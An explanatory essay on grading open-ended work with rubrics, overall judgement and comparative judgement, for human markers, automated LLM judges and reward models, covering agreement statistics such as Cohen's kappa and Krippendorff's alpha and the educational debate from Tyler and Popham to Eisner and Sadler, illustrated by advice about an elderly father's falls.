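# Rubrics and overall judgement in grading open-ended work, for human markers, automated judges and reward models

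## What rubrics, overall marks and comparisons are, and how agreement is measured

A rubric is a written set of criteria for scoring a response, with a rule for turning the verdicts on those criteria into a score. Teachers and examiners use rubrics to mark essays, presentations and practical work. AI developers have also adopted them, first to evaluate what language models write and then to train the models. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of that work, dates the move towards explicit criteria to about 2023. The main alternative is overall judgement, in which a competent person considers the whole response and gives one verdict without scoring separate criteria.

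The choice between a rubric and an overall judgement matters for open-ended work, where there is no model answer (a reference response that everyone accepts as correct) to check against. If a question has a known answer, the marker only has to check the response against it, so the choice makes little difference.

### One reply, four scores

Suppose a woman asks whether she should move her father into her home. He is 81, lives alone two hours away, and has fallen twice since he started a new blood-pressure tablet. She has a spare room and works full-time, and her husband has doubts.

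Reply A is long, warm and in favour of the move. It gives good practical advice on grab rails, asking her employer for flexible hours and raising the matter with her husband. Its only line on the falls is that some unsteadiness is normal at 81 and the rails will help. It has nothing on whether the father wants to leave his house.

The simplest way to score Reply A is with an unaided overall mark. A marker reads it, likes it, and gives it 7 out of 10.

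With a holistic rubric, the marker still gives a single verdict, but does so by choosing among levels that each have a written description of overall quality. Suppose that level 3 of four is "practical advice that fits the asker's situation, with at most one important matter missing", and level 2 is "sensible but generic advice, or advice with several important matters missing". Reply A fits neither description very well, because its advice is far from generic but leaves out the father's wishes and says little about the falls. After some hesitation, the marker gives it a 2.

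With an analytic rubric, the marker scores each criterion separately. An aggregation rule, here a plain sum of points, then combines these scores into a total.

| Criterion | Points | Verdict on Reply A |
|---|---|---|
| Takes up what the father himself wants | 3 | Not met |
| Deals with the falls | 2 | Met |
| Weighs the effect on her job and marriage | 2 | Met |
| Offers an alternative to moving him in | 2 | Not met |
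| Suggests a step she could reverse, such as a trial stay | 1 | Not met |
| Total | 10 | 4 |

The fourth way needs a second reply. Reply B is short and rather blunt. It opens by asking what the father wants, urges her to have a doctor look at the new tablet, and proposes a month's trial stay before anyone sells a house. It leaves out the husband and the job. The marker sees the two replies together and prefers B, having noticed only then that A leaves out the father's wishes. One such decision shows which reply the marker prefers, but not by how much. Comparative judgement collects many of these decisions and uses a statistical model to compute a scale from them.

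The same reply has received 7 out of 10, level 2 of 4, 4 out of 10, and second place out of two. Nothing in the reply settles which is right. The 4 out of 10 depends heavily on someone's decision to assign three points to the father's wishes, and the 7 depends on whatever the marker happened to notice.

The rubric in the table is task-specific, so its criteria are useless for a question about changing careers. A general rubric covers a family of tasks, with criteria such as "takes account of the wishes of everyone affected". It takes less work to write and can be used on thousands of questions, but for each question the marker has to work out who is affected and what taking account of their wishes would involve. In schools, a teacher can also show pupils a general rubric before they start work, whereas a task-specific one would give away the answers.

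Many educators use "rubric" only for criteria that come with descriptions of several levels of performance, and would call the table above a checklist. AI researchers use the word more loosely. Chen and colleagues count lists of yes-or-no propositions as "atomic" rubrics, and they call any single overall score "holistic", even if the judge had no level descriptions to choose from. A teacher would call a score given without those descriptions an unaided mark. An analytic rubric can also mix kinds of criteria. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a software framework that accepts binary criteria (met or not met), ordinal ones (steps on an ordered scale) and nominal ones (categories with no order).

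### Machine markers without an answer key

An automated judge is a language model prompted to score a response or to pick the better of two. It can use any of the four methods above. A reward model is a model whose scores are used to train another model. The model in training writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring replies more likely.

In mathematics and programming, developers can often do without either. A program compares the final number with a stored answer, or runs the submitted code against a set of tests. Chen and colleagues report that training on such checks worked well in both fields but left a gap in open-ended tasks, where no program can establish correctness. Rao and Callison-Burch call these tasks "non-verifiable".

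The question about the father is one of them. It has no stored answer, and two good replies could recommend opposite things. Waiting to see how the move turns out would take months and still wouldn't show how the other choice would have gone. An automated judge can establish that Reply A has a sentence about the falls, but it can only judge whether the whole reply is good advice, using a rubric or what it learned in training. A reward model can't establish this either. Developers commonly train one on people's choices between pairs of replies, so its score is a prediction of which reply people would prefer, which makes it an indirect form of overall judgement.

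### When two markers agree and are both wrong

When there is no answer key, the usual way to test a marker is to compare their scores with another marker's. This tests reliability, which is how far scores stay the same when the marker, the occasion or the run changes. Agreement between markers cannot establish validity, which is how far scores reflect the quality they are meant to measure.

In the second row of the table, two markers independently decide that Reply A deals with the falls. It does have a reasonable-sounding sentence about them, but the falls began after a new tablet, and the useful advice was to have a doctor review the tablet, as Reply B suggests. Reply A tells the woman that unsteadiness is normal, which makes that review less likely. The markers agree perfectly but are both wrong, and a third marker with the same background would probably make the same mistake.

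The wording of the criterion is partly to blame. "Deals with the falls" could mean "mentions them" or "gives sound advice about them", and a teaching page from Ohio State University treats such ambiguity as a problem of validity as well as reliability. The criterion "Advises a medical review of the new tablet" would have caught the error, but only someone who already knew about the tablet could have written it.

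Agreement statistics cannot detect a mistake that markers share. *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data* (Hallgren, 2012) sets out the standard model, in which an observed score is a true score plus an error, and reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true scores. A reliability of 0.80 means that 80% of the variation comes from true scores and 20% from error. Researchers cannot observe true scores, so they estimate the variation in them from what the markers' scores have in common. If the same soothing sentences mislead two markers, their shared mistake becomes part of the estimated true-score variation.

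Automated judges show the separation clearly because they can be extremely repeatable. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes judges that gave nearly the same verdicts when they evaluated the same items again (an agreement coefficient above 0.95) but had a severe position bias, meaning that a response's position in the prompt swayed the verdict. Such a judge might choose Reply A every time because Reply A always comes first. Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, passes on a related warning about human markers, that training them until they are forced into consensus can make their ratings less independent and threaten the validity of the scores.

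Low reliability is still a serious fault, because a mark that depends on who read the reply cannot be measuring the quality of the reply well.

### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of responses on which two markers give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but chance can inflate it. Hallgren gives the example of two people who each label 10% of cases "depressed" and 90% "not depressed" at random, and who will therefore agree on 82% of cases. Counting neighbouring scores as agreement inflates the figure further. Stemler notes that on a four-point scale nearly all scores are neighbours, so a figure below 90% would be surprising. When Rao and Callison-Burch compared an automated judge with reference labels on four ordinal criteria for chatbot replies, it matched the label exactly in 38 to 58% of cases and came within one step in 85 to 93%.

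Cohen's kappa corrects for chance. With Po for the observed agreement and Pe for the agreement that chance alone would produce,

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

The numerator is the agreement the markers achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved beyond chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

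Hallgren works through a table of 100 diagnoses. The same counts will do for two markers who decide whether each of 100 replies takes up what the father wants:

| | Marker 1: not met | Marker 1: met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker 2: not met | 42 | 13 | 55 |
| Marker 2: met | 8 | 37 | 45 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The markers agree on 42 + 37 = 79 replies, so Po is 0.79. Marker 1 answers "met" 50% of the time and marker 2 45%. If they answered at random at those rates, they would both answer "met" in 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.225 of cases and both "not met" in 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.275, which makes Pe 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.79 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.58.

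Now suppose the criterion is easier and most replies meet it. The markers again disagree on 21 replies, split 13 and 8 as before, but 77 of the 79 agreements are "met" and only 2 are "not met". Marker 1 now answers "met" 90 times and marker 2 85 times. Chance agreement rises to 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78, and kappa drops to 0.01 / 0.22, or about 0.05, although percentage agreement is still 79%.

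Statisticians call this the paradox of high agreement and low kappa, and researchers on automated judges have drawn opposite conclusions from it about whether to use kappa. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are lopsided by design. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which studies replies to users who show signs of psychosis, uses kappa because lopsided verdicts were expected and the paper describes kappa as robust to them.

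Each is partly right. Kappa does remove the agreement expected by chance when nearly everything passes. In the second example, 23 replies got a fail from at least one marker but only 2 got a fail from both, so there is very little evidence that the markers can recognise a failure. But 23 replies are also weak evidence that they can't, and they might do well on a batch with more failures. One of the substitutes in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* is PABAK, a kappa adjusted for prevalence and bias. For two categories it equals twice the observed agreement minus one, which gives 0.58 in both examples. This removes the paradox by ignoring how common each verdict is. Reporting the full table would be better than any of these figures alone.

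Kappa is often noticeably lower than raw agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study with agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data. Rao and Callison-Burch had two automated judges apply 931 criteria to the output of three AI research tools. The judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53.

### The other measures

Kappa treats all disagreements equally, which suits a yes-or-no criterion but ignores how far apart two scores are on a scale. Weighted kappa penalises larger gaps more. With the common quadratic weights, a gap of two steps counts four times as much as a gap of one.

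The intraclass correlation is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses. One version measures absolute agreement and falls if one marker is harsher throughout, while another measures consistency and is unaffected by that harshness.

Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) explains that alpha works for any number of markers and any type of scale, even when some scores are missing.

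Rank correlation, usually Spearman's or Kendall's coefficient, measures only how closely two markers agree on the order of the responses. If one marker gives three responses 8, 6 and 5 and another gives them 5, 3 and 2, the rank correlation is a perfect 1, although the markers gave no response the same mark.

Whether that last result is good news depends on what the scores are for. Stemler separates consensus, where markers give the same score, from consistency, where their scores differ in a predictable way. Consistency is enough for deciding which of two chatbots gives better advice, but not for deciding whether work meets a pass mark. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports several statistics because an automated judge that is too strict by a constant amount can correlate highly with human graders while giving marks far from theirs, and may therefore disagree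 with them about who passes.

### Why a 0.7 on one measure is not a 0.7 on another

These coefficients can give very different values for the same ratings, even though 1 is the best value for all of them. In *On the Usefulness of Interrater Reliability Coefficients*, Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2018) compared 20 coefficients on four datasets, leaving out those that did not fit a given dataset. In one, an artificial dataset in which four raters scored the credibility of 20 videotaped testimonies, the values ranged from 0.04 to 0.92. Some of that spread comes from using coefficients for unordered categories on an ordered scale, but the coefficients designed for the scale still ranged from 0.10 to 0.92.

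Even a single coefficient can give different values for the same ratings, depending on how it treats the scores. Krippendorff computes alpha four ways for one small set of ratings and gets 0.74 when he treats the scores as categories, 0.82 when he treats them as ranks, 0.85 when he uses the distances between them, and 0.80 when he uses their ratios.

The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. In the chatbot test by Rao and Callison-Burch, the judge's exact-match rate was 87% for factual accuracy and below 60% for how natural a reply sounded. Its kappa was higher for naturalness, at 0.72 compared with 0.64 for factual accuracy, but the naturalness kappa is quadratic-weighted and the accuracy kappa is unweighted. Rao and Callison-Burch warn against ranking the criteria by those kappas.

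Using the same version of kappa throughout does not fully solve the problem, because kappa depends on how common each verdict is. Stemler relays the point that kappas from different items or studies are comparable only if these base rates are identical. In the psychosis study, kappa between a single automated judge and the human consensus ranged from 0.34 to 1.00, depending on the judge and the criterion. Some criteria may be harder to judge, or failures may just have been rarer on some of them, and we cannot separate these explanations using the kappas alone.

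The same difficulty undermines the popular labels that call a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Hallgren also gives Krippendorff's stricter rule, which is to discount conclusions based on any value below 0.67. The 0.58 in the worked table counts as moderate agreement under the popular labels but is too low to use under Krippendorff's rule.

A sounder test is whether the judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, measured on the same responses with the same statistic. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) does this by comparing the automated judge's kappas with the ten kappas from pairing five expert annotators. High agreement doesn't show that the marks are correct, because if the people all passed the line about unsteadiness being normal at 81, a judge that also passes it will score very well.

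## The argument over behavioural objectives and expert judgement

The rubric used on Reply A assumes that someone can write down what a good answer will contain before reading any answers. Educators argued about that assumption for decades before anyone graded chatbot answers. It affects how much weight to give agreement between markers, because two markers who faithfully follow a list that leaves out something important will agree on the wrong score.

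The argument started over how to plan lessons. In the mid-twentieth century, a group of American educators wanted every course to begin by stating, precisely enough to measure, what students would be able to do by the end. Their opponents, some of them from the arts and humanities, replied that nobody can specify the most valuable results of teaching beforehand.

### Objectives that a stranger could check

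In *Basic Principles of Curriculum and Instruction* (1949), the American educator Ralph Tyler described education as a process of changing people's behaviour, by which he meant their thinking and feeling as well as their visible actions. An objective should therefore name the kind of behaviour the student should acquire and the content it applies to, rather than what the teacher will do or just a topic. Evaluation then means finding out whether the change has happened.

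Robert Mager, a writer on training, turned this into a formula in the early 1960s. A George Mason University page, *Techniques & Methods for Writing Objectives & Performance Outcomes*, summarises its three parts. The performance is what the learner must be able to do, the conditions are the circumstances in which they must do it, and the criterion is how well they must do it to count as competent. An objective for a nursing course might be that, given a list of twenty common medicines and no reference book, the student will mark the ones that can cause falls, with at most two errors. The marking is the performance, the list and the missing reference book are the conditions, and the limit of two errors is the criterion.

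That objective was written so that anyone with the answer key could check it. *Mager's Tips on Instructional Objectives*, an adaptation of his book, lists "false criteria" among the common pitfalls. One of Mager's examples is the phrase "to the satisfaction of the instructor", which fairly describes overall judgement and leaves the student to guess what would satisfy the instructor.

A rubric criterion has much the same form. "Suggests a step she could reverse, such as a trial stay" names a performance, the question about the father supplies the conditions, and one such step is enough to meet the standard. A rubric that describes several levels has several standards, where Mager's objective has one. The main difference is that a rubric criterion concerns one piece of work, whereas Mager's objective concerns what a person can do in general.

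James Popham, of the University of California, Los Angeles, was probably the most combative defender of measurable objectives. In his 1968 paper *Probing the Validity of Arguments against Behavioral Goals*, he answered objections one by one. One objection was that trivial goals are the easiest to measure. Popham replied that writing goals down lets people see which ones are trivial and discard them. Another was that the arts and humanities are hard to measure. He replied that teachers in those subjects judge students' work all the time, so they must be using some criteria and ought to make them public.

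Popham's second reply applies to the marker who gave Reply A 7 out of 10. If that marker had to write down the reasons for the 7, it would be obvious that the father's wishes were not among them. But Popham's reply assumes that a person who uses a criterion can also state it, which his opponents denied.

### Judgement without a standard fixed in advance

Elliot Eisner, who taught art and education at Stanford University, published "Educational Objectives: Help or Hindrance?" in 1967. He argued that teaching has too many outcomes for anyone to foresee, and that teachers often discover worthwhile aims in the middle of an activity. He borrowed the philosopher John Dewey's distinction between applying a standard and making a judgement. A teacher can apply a standard to spelling, because the right answer exists beforehand, but has to make a judgement about a particular student's painting or essay.

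Eisner did not want to abolish measurable objectives. His later lecture, *Emerging models for educational evaluation* (Eisner, 1985), set out three kinds of objective, including instructional and expressive objectives. With an instructional objective, such as correct spelling, the teacher knows the answer in advance. With an expressive objective, the teacher plans an activity without fixing its result and afterwards looks at what each student got from it.

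Eisner called the remaining kind Type III. It sets a tightly specified problem that has any number of solutions. For example, a client might ask a designer for a cosmetics container that can be made on a vacuum press and sold for under fifty cents. In his classroom example, a teacher asks children to improve the traffic near their school without building any new streets. The teacher judges their plans against the specifications of the problem rather than a solution prepared in advance.

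The question about the father looks like Type III. The woman has given the constraints: a spare room, a full-time job, a doubtful husband and two falls. Several of the rubric's criteria come directly from these, so on Eisner's own account a rubric is of some use here for checking whether a reply fits the problem as she set it. It is easier to find out whether his designer's solution works, because a client can see whether the product costs less than fifty cents, while the woman has no such check on the advice.

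For the rest of the work, Eisner proposed the methods of art criticism. A critic must be able to perceive the elements of a work and how they interact, and to describe them so that a less perceptive person can see them too. In other writings he called the first ability connoisseurship and the second criticism. He meant these methods for whole classrooms and school programmes, as a complement to measurement.

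He expected the objection that this is only one person's taste, and he answered that other people can check criticism against the work. If the critic points to something and nobody else can see it, the criticism has failed. A critic of Reply A might say that its warmth distracts from its thin advice, and point to the sentence about unsteadiness being normal at 81. Anyone can reread that sentence and judge whether the remark is fair, which they couldn't do if the critic had given only a score of 7 out of 10.

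Still, the check shows only that the feature is there. A second critic could point just as accurately to A's sensible advice about flexible hours and rank A above B. Both critics would pass Eisner's test, so it can't be used to decide between their rankings.

The British curriculum theorist Lawrence Stenhouse went further in *An Introduction to Curriculum Research and Development* (1975). He accepted that objectives suit training in a skill or the learning of facts. But he argued that bringing students into a field of knowledge is different, because knowledge is something to think with, and that such teaching succeeds to the extent that nobody can predict what students will do with that knowledge. A marker who decides in advance what a good history essay will argue cannot properly credit a better essay that argues something else.

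One answer to Stenhouse is that a teacher can predict the qualities of a good essay without being able to predict its contents. For example, a teacher can require a student to deal with the evidence against their conclusion about the causes of a war without knowing what that conclusion will be. Stenhouse did not deny that disciplines have such standards. His argument is much stronger against a criterion like "offers an alternative to moving him in", which prescribes specific content, than against "takes account of the wishes of everyone affected", which leaves the content open.

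### Knowing more than anyone can write down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi supplied the theory behind much of this. In *Personal Knowledge* and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he argued that people know more than they can tell. Someone can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to explain how. Polanyi thought the rules of a skilled practice are mostly maxims, his term for rules that help only those who already have some grasp of the practice.

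Many rubric criteria are maxims in his sense. A doctor who specialises in old age reads "deals with the falls" and thinks of the new tablet, but the phrase did not help the markers who passed Reply A.

*Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) applies Polanyi's idea to marking by describing two kinds of quality that cannot appear on a list of criteria. Some qualities have no name yet, and markers can use a metaphor or a long description until they have one. Others, Sadler suggests, may be impossible to put into words even in principle, and people learn to recognise them only through shared experience.

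The practical objection is that knowledge nobody can state is hard to teach. Sadler's answer is to have students make overall judgements of many pieces of work, including other students' work and an anonymous answer by the teacher, and write down their reasons after each judgement. They would see that very different answers can deserve the same grade, and that a polished piece containing everything it should can still not work as a whole. Exemplars (sample responses that illustrate a level of quality) can therefore convey something that criteria can't express.

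But exemplars are ambiguous too. A new marker who sees Reply B labelled "good" might conclude that good replies are short and blunt. To learn that B is good because it connects the falls with the tablet, the marker needs either a second good reply that is long and gentle and makes the same connection, or someone to point the connection out. Anyone who can point it out can also add it to the rubric as a criterion, so it is a poor example of knowledge that nobody could state. A better example might be the tact with which a reply raises the husband's doubts.

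### Sadler on criteria that overlap or are missing

Sadler, an Australian specialist in assessment, wrote mainly about university work that has no single correct answer. He criticised analytic rubrics whose criteria students receive in advance. He set holistic rubrics aside and exempted tasks whose criteria fully define quality, such as a technical problem where only effectiveness, efficiency and robustness matter.

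For everything else, he argued that analytic marking and overall judgement would give different grades to many pieces of work, even if markers never made an error. His evidence came mostly from conversations with academics about their own marking (a kind of evidence discussed in a later section), along with published research on judgement. Some steps in his argument are better than others.

An analytic rubric treats each criterion as a separate property, but Sadler reports that the criteria tend to overlap once marking starts. The first few may cover nearly everything notable about a piece of work, leaving little for the rest.

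The rubric for the woman's question has this fault. Reply B proposes a month's trial stay, which plainly meets "suggests a step she could reverse", but it's less clear whether it meets "offers an alternative to moving him in". A marker who thinks a month's visit isn't a move will say it does and give B 8 out of 10, while one who sees the visit as the first stage of moving in will say it doesn't and give B 6.

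A rubric writer can fix much of this. The criterion "Offers a way for him to stay in his own home" would settle the case of the trial stay, although it might overlap with the criterion about the father's wishes. Sadler accepts that a scheme can produce a grade without fully distinct criteria. He worries more about feedback, because a student who tries to improve on one criterion may also change how the work does on three others.

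No usable list of criteria can be complete. Published rubrics for essays commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler had earlier collected more than 50 from published lists and could have added more. Any rubric is therefore a sample from a larger pool, and some work will have important features that it leaves out.

The five criteria for the father omit obvious considerations, such as who would be with him while his daughter is at work, whether her house has stairs, what friends he would leave behind, and who would pay.

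Sadler proposes a strict two-part test of whether a set of criteria covers enough. Nobody should be able to find or write an outstanding piece of work that falls short on some of the criteria, or a mediocre one that is strong on all of them. The rubric for the question about the father fails the second part. A Reply C could consist of five stock sentences telling the woman to ask her father what he wants, have a doctor look into the falls, think about her job and marriage, consider carers at his home, and try a short stay first. It would score 10 out of 10 without bringing her any closer to a decision.

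Defenders of rubrics use nearly the same test. *Making Assessment Meaningful with Rubrics* (2024) repeats the American educator Grant Wiggins's rule of thumb that the criteria are wrong if a student can score highly on every one and still not perform well at the task. Wiggins would therefore treat Reply C as a reason to rewrite the rubric, whereas Sadler would expect such a case with any list of criteria short enough to use.

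Which of them is right depends on whether revising the rubric makes high-scoring bad replies rarer and harder to write. If it does, the rubric's remaining gaps matter less with each revision, but if new bad replies keep turning up as easily as before, Sadler has the stronger argument.

### Criteria that come to light during marking

Sometimes a marker knows exactly why a piece of work stands out, but the reason isn't on the list of criteria. Sadler calls this an emergent criterion. For example, the person who wrote the criterion "deals with the falls" had not connected the falls with the tablet. Reply B does connect them, and the marker realises from reading it that a medical review is the most important advice to give about the falls.

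Under the rubric as written, the marker can't use this discovery. A and B each include something about the falls, so each gets two points. A university teacher who publishes a list of criteria has also, in effect, promised to use only those. Sadler thinks it clearly unacceptable to give the extra credit under some other heading. So the marker can either keep the promise and give a grade that seems wrong, or break it and hide the real reason for the grade.

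Markers can add the new criterion and mark every reply again, but this takes a lot of work, and with students it still changes the rules after they have submitted their answers. Changing the rules matters much less when a developer is comparing chatbots, because the developer has no obligation to tell a chatbot in advance how it will be marked.

Criteria that emerge during marking can also be bad. A marker who enjoys Reply A might decide halfway through that worried daughters need reassurance, and start giving credit for it. A fixed list would prevent this, just as it stops the marker who has noticed the tablet from giving credit for that. Sadler shows what is lost by using a fixed list, but to judge whether that loss is worth accepting, we would need to know how often the criteria markers discover are better than the ones they started with.

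### When the total contradicts the marker

Sadler's last step is to argue that adding up scores lets a strong result on one criterion make up for a weak one on another, and that expert markers may not think that way.

Suppose the rubric now includes a criterion for recommending a medical review of the tablet. Someone improves Reply A by adding a question about the father's wishes, a paragraph on carers at home and a trial stay, but leaves in the claim that some unsteadiness is normal at 81. The improved reply misses only the new criterion and scores 8 out of 10. But it could lead the woman to ignore a side effect that might injure her father, so a doctor might well fail it.

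The opposite case is a two-sentence Reply D, which advises her to decide nothing until a doctor has looked at the tablet, because the reason for the move may disappear if the falls stop. It earns 2 points, or 3 from a generous marker, but it may be the most useful reply of all.

The doctor who fails the improved Reply A is applying what Sadler calls a conjunctive rule, which requires work to reach a minimum on every criterion that matters. A marker who gives D the top grade for a single insight is applying a disjunctive rule, under which one outstanding quality is enough.

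Criteria can also interact, so that meeting two together is worth more or less than meeting each separately. A trial stay is good advice if the father is willing to come, but if nobody has asked him, it may just be a month of pressure. Six criteria have 15 possible pairs, as Sadler points out, and more than 40 larger combinations. The usual analytic rubric accounts for none of them.

These cases count against adding up points, but there are other ways to combine verdicts on criteria. A rubric could state that any reply with dangerous medical advice fails, whatever its total. Sadler doubts that more elaborate rules would help much in practice, partly because expert markers may not know what rule they follow and may use different rules at different grades. He is probably right that no rule will reproduce everything an expert does, but the rule about dangerous advice could still be worth having.

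Sadler spends little time on what it proves when the total contradicts the marker's impression. He says markers tend to trust the impression, and some adjust the scores on separate criteria until the total matches it. But for Reply A, the rubric's 4 was more accurate than the 7 from the first marker, who overlooked the father's wishes. When the total and the impression disagree, the marker has good reason to reread the reply but no reason yet to assume that the total is wrong.

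### Bias, appeals and the right to an explanation

Sadler ends by claiming that overall judgement is potentially the truer method, because it can take in criteria that nobody listed and combinations that no formula covers. His claim depends on the judging being done properly. This condition is very important because a judge who is free to consider everything can also consider the wrong things, such as how pleasant a reply is to read.

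Sadler acknowledges the faults of overall marking, which researchers have recorded since the 1920s. An average essay gets a lower mark after a run of good ones, and markers become more lenient or more severe as they work through a pile. What they know of a student's character can affect the grade, as can the student's race, ethnicity or gender. He sees little reason to think the smaller judgements in an analytic rubric are free of these faults. For example, a marker who dislikes B's bluntness could decide that merely asking what the father wants doesn't count as "taking it up".

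That is true, but the analytic rubric leaves a record. If one marker keeps withholding the points for the father's wishes from blunt replies while colleagues award them, somebody can notice and ask why. If the marker instead takes two points off an overall score for the same reason, the only trace is a slightly low mark.

An unexplained mark is also hard to contest, because the student has no completed rubric with a particular row to dispute. *Understanding Rubrics*, from ASCD, an American association of educators, argues that rubrics improve students' work by making the teacher's expectations clear. In *The Trouble with Rubrics*, Kohn can imagine a teacher glancing at a rubric while planning a unit, but objects to giving it to students as a guide. A rubric can also help the teacher refuse an appeal. Kohn mentions a girl who disliked rubrics because they let the teacher prove that the girl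 had known what to do.

Sadler's best reply on this point is that the explanation may be false. If the marker decided on the grade first and filled in the rows afterwards, a student who disputes a row is disputing something that didn't determine the grade. He calls the effect a "veil of rigour". An overall judgement at least isn't presented as a calculation, and it can come with written reasons of the kind Eisner wanted, though those could also be invented afterwards.

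### Popham's later attack on rubrics

Nearly thirty years after defending measurable objectives, Popham criticised the rubrics that had grown out of them. *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (Popham, 1997) called the vast majority of these rubrics "instructionally fraudulent" because they claimed to help teaching but did not.

He objected first to task-specific criteria. One test showed students a cross-section of a vacuum bottle and asked which materials people had to invent before such bottles could come into wide use. The criteria all concerned that picture, so they gave teachers no guidance on what to teach. Excessively general criteria didn't help either, because they described a good answer as good without explaining what made it so. Other rubrics were so long that teachers wouldn't use them. He also blamed teachers for confusing the test with the skill it measured, so that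 students practised one particular problem and might struggle with a different one.

His remedy was a rubric of no more than one or two pages, with three to five criteria that each named a teachable part of the skill and applied to many tasks. He admitted that such a rubric would leave more room for interpretation. He wrote that task-specific criteria probably make scoring faster and agreement more likely, and that long, detailed rules generally do too. He advised rubric writers to put usefulness for teaching ahead of agreement when they had to choose between them.

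Popham offered no data for any of this, and his advice depends on his purpose. By his standard, the rubric for the father is worthless because it is task-specific. That hardly matters if the only aim is to score replies to this question, and his own remarks suggest that a specific rubric would work better for that. His objection matters when a student or model is supposed to learn from the scores, so developers who train models also have to choose between specific criteria and general principles.

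He still disagreed with Eisner. He believed that rubric writers could break a skill into parts, name them and teach them, and said he had seen it done often enough to be confident.

### Standards that live in a community

Popham made fun of a top level described as "a superior response to the task". Dylan Wiliam, a British assessment researcher, had already suggested how such empty words might work well. In *Assessing Authentic Tasks* (1994) and later papers, he described "construct-referenced assessment", in which markers share an idea of quality that they have built up by marking the same work and arguing about it. The written description reminds them of the standard but doesn't define it, so an outsider with only the document couldn't apply the standard.

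Regulations for doctoral theses ask for an original contribution to knowledge. An outsider would find this too vague to apply, but experienced examiners in the same field often know what it means for a particular thesis. They share what Polanyi called tacit knowledge, and this limits the individual connoisseur, who has to persuade colleagues.

A remark from the other side of the debate fits Wiliam's proposal well. ASCD's *Making Assessment Meaningful* reports that teachers who might differ widely without common criteria give much more consistent ratings with a rubric. It quotes a specialist named Spandel on the "tremendously high reliability" of teachers "who are able to assimilate and accept the criteria". That is a large qualification, because if only those teachers agree, some of the agreement may come from how well they have absorbed the criteria, and the rubric itself may contribute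 less than its supporters suppose.

A community standard doesn't protect against a mistake that the markers share, such as passing Reply A's line about unsteadiness, and their meetings will make them more confident in it. A newcomer who objects may seem not to have learned the standard yet. A written criterion about reviewing the tablet would give that newcomer something to cite.

### Which of these claims evidence could settle

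Whether rubrics make markers agree can be tested empirically. A researcher could give the same rubric to two groups of equally qualified markers, one that had discussed it together and one that had not, to find out how much of the effect comes from the rubric itself. If Wiliam is right, the markers who had not discussed it should agree much less.

Sadler's main claim, that analytic marking and overall judgement would differ even without marking errors, can also be tested. Researchers can't remove the errors, but they can cancel most of the random error by having many people mark each reply by each method and averaging the results. If Reply D still averages low under the rubric and high under overall judgement, the difference comes from the methods. Averaging would not remove a bias that the markers share.

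His two-part test of coverage could be run as a contest. People would try to write bad replies that score 10 and good replies that score 3, and the rubric writer would fix the rubric between rounds. Testing the claim for exemplars would require only two groups of new markers, one trained on sample replies and the other on written criteria. Both groups would then mark replies that neither had seen.

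Testing which method gives the truer mark is harder. Sadler points out that there is no outside measure of quality to check grades against, only other people's judgements. In the father's case this is partly too pessimistic, because specialists can establish whether the advice about the falls is medically sound, but they have no such authority on how much his wishes should count against his daughter's job.

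An experiment probably can't test Polanyi's strongest claim, that some knowledge cannot be put into words even in principle. People who fail to state a criterion might simply not have found the words yet, and stating one would remove a single example without refuting the claim. Much of the disagreement between Tyler and Stenhouse is about what education is for, and data can inform that question but not settle it. Likewise, someone has to choose how many points the rubric gives to the father's wishes, though an experiment can show how the ranking of the replies would change if they were worth one point or five instead of three.

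## The measurement theory of adding up criteria

Sadler doubted that any formula could reproduce an expert's grade, but most rubrics use one to produce the final grade. We can work out some of what the formula gains and loses with simple arithmetic before anyone marks a reply.

### The weighted score

The usual formula appears in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a paper on training language models with rubrics. For each criterion i, the marker records a verdict sᵢ, which is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Each criterion also has a weight wᵢ, which is negative for a penalty, meaning something the response should avoid. Then

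score = (sum of wᵢsᵢ over all criteria) / (sum of the positive wᵢ)

and any result below 0 counts as 0. Penalties stay out of the denominator, so a response that meets every positive criterion and incurs no penalty scores exactly 1.

Reply A meets the criteria on the falls and on the woman's job and marriage, so it scores (2 + 2)/10 = 0.40. Suppose the rubric writer adds a penalty of −3 for telling her that the falls are just part of old age. A's line about unsteadiness being normal at 81 triggers the penalty, and the score drops to (2 + 2 − 3)/10 = 0.10. But if A also asked what the father wants, it would gain three points and score 0.40 again, even though it would still contain the bad medical advice.

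### How averaging reduces error

Suppose a rubric has K criteria of equal weight, and the marker's verdict on each contains a random error with variance s². Let r be the correlation between the errors on any two criteria. The variance of the mean error has K variance terms and K(K − 1) covariance terms, all divided by K²:

[K s² + K(K − 1) r s²] / K² = s²[r + (1 − r)/K]

With ten criteria and s² = 1, the variance is 0.10 if the errors are unrelated (r = 0) and 0.55 if r = 0.5. The typical error, which is the square root of the variance, falls from 1 to 0.32 in the first case but only to 0.74 in the second. Adding more criteria barely helps in the second case, because the variance cannot fall below r. Even a hundred criteria would leave it at 0.505.

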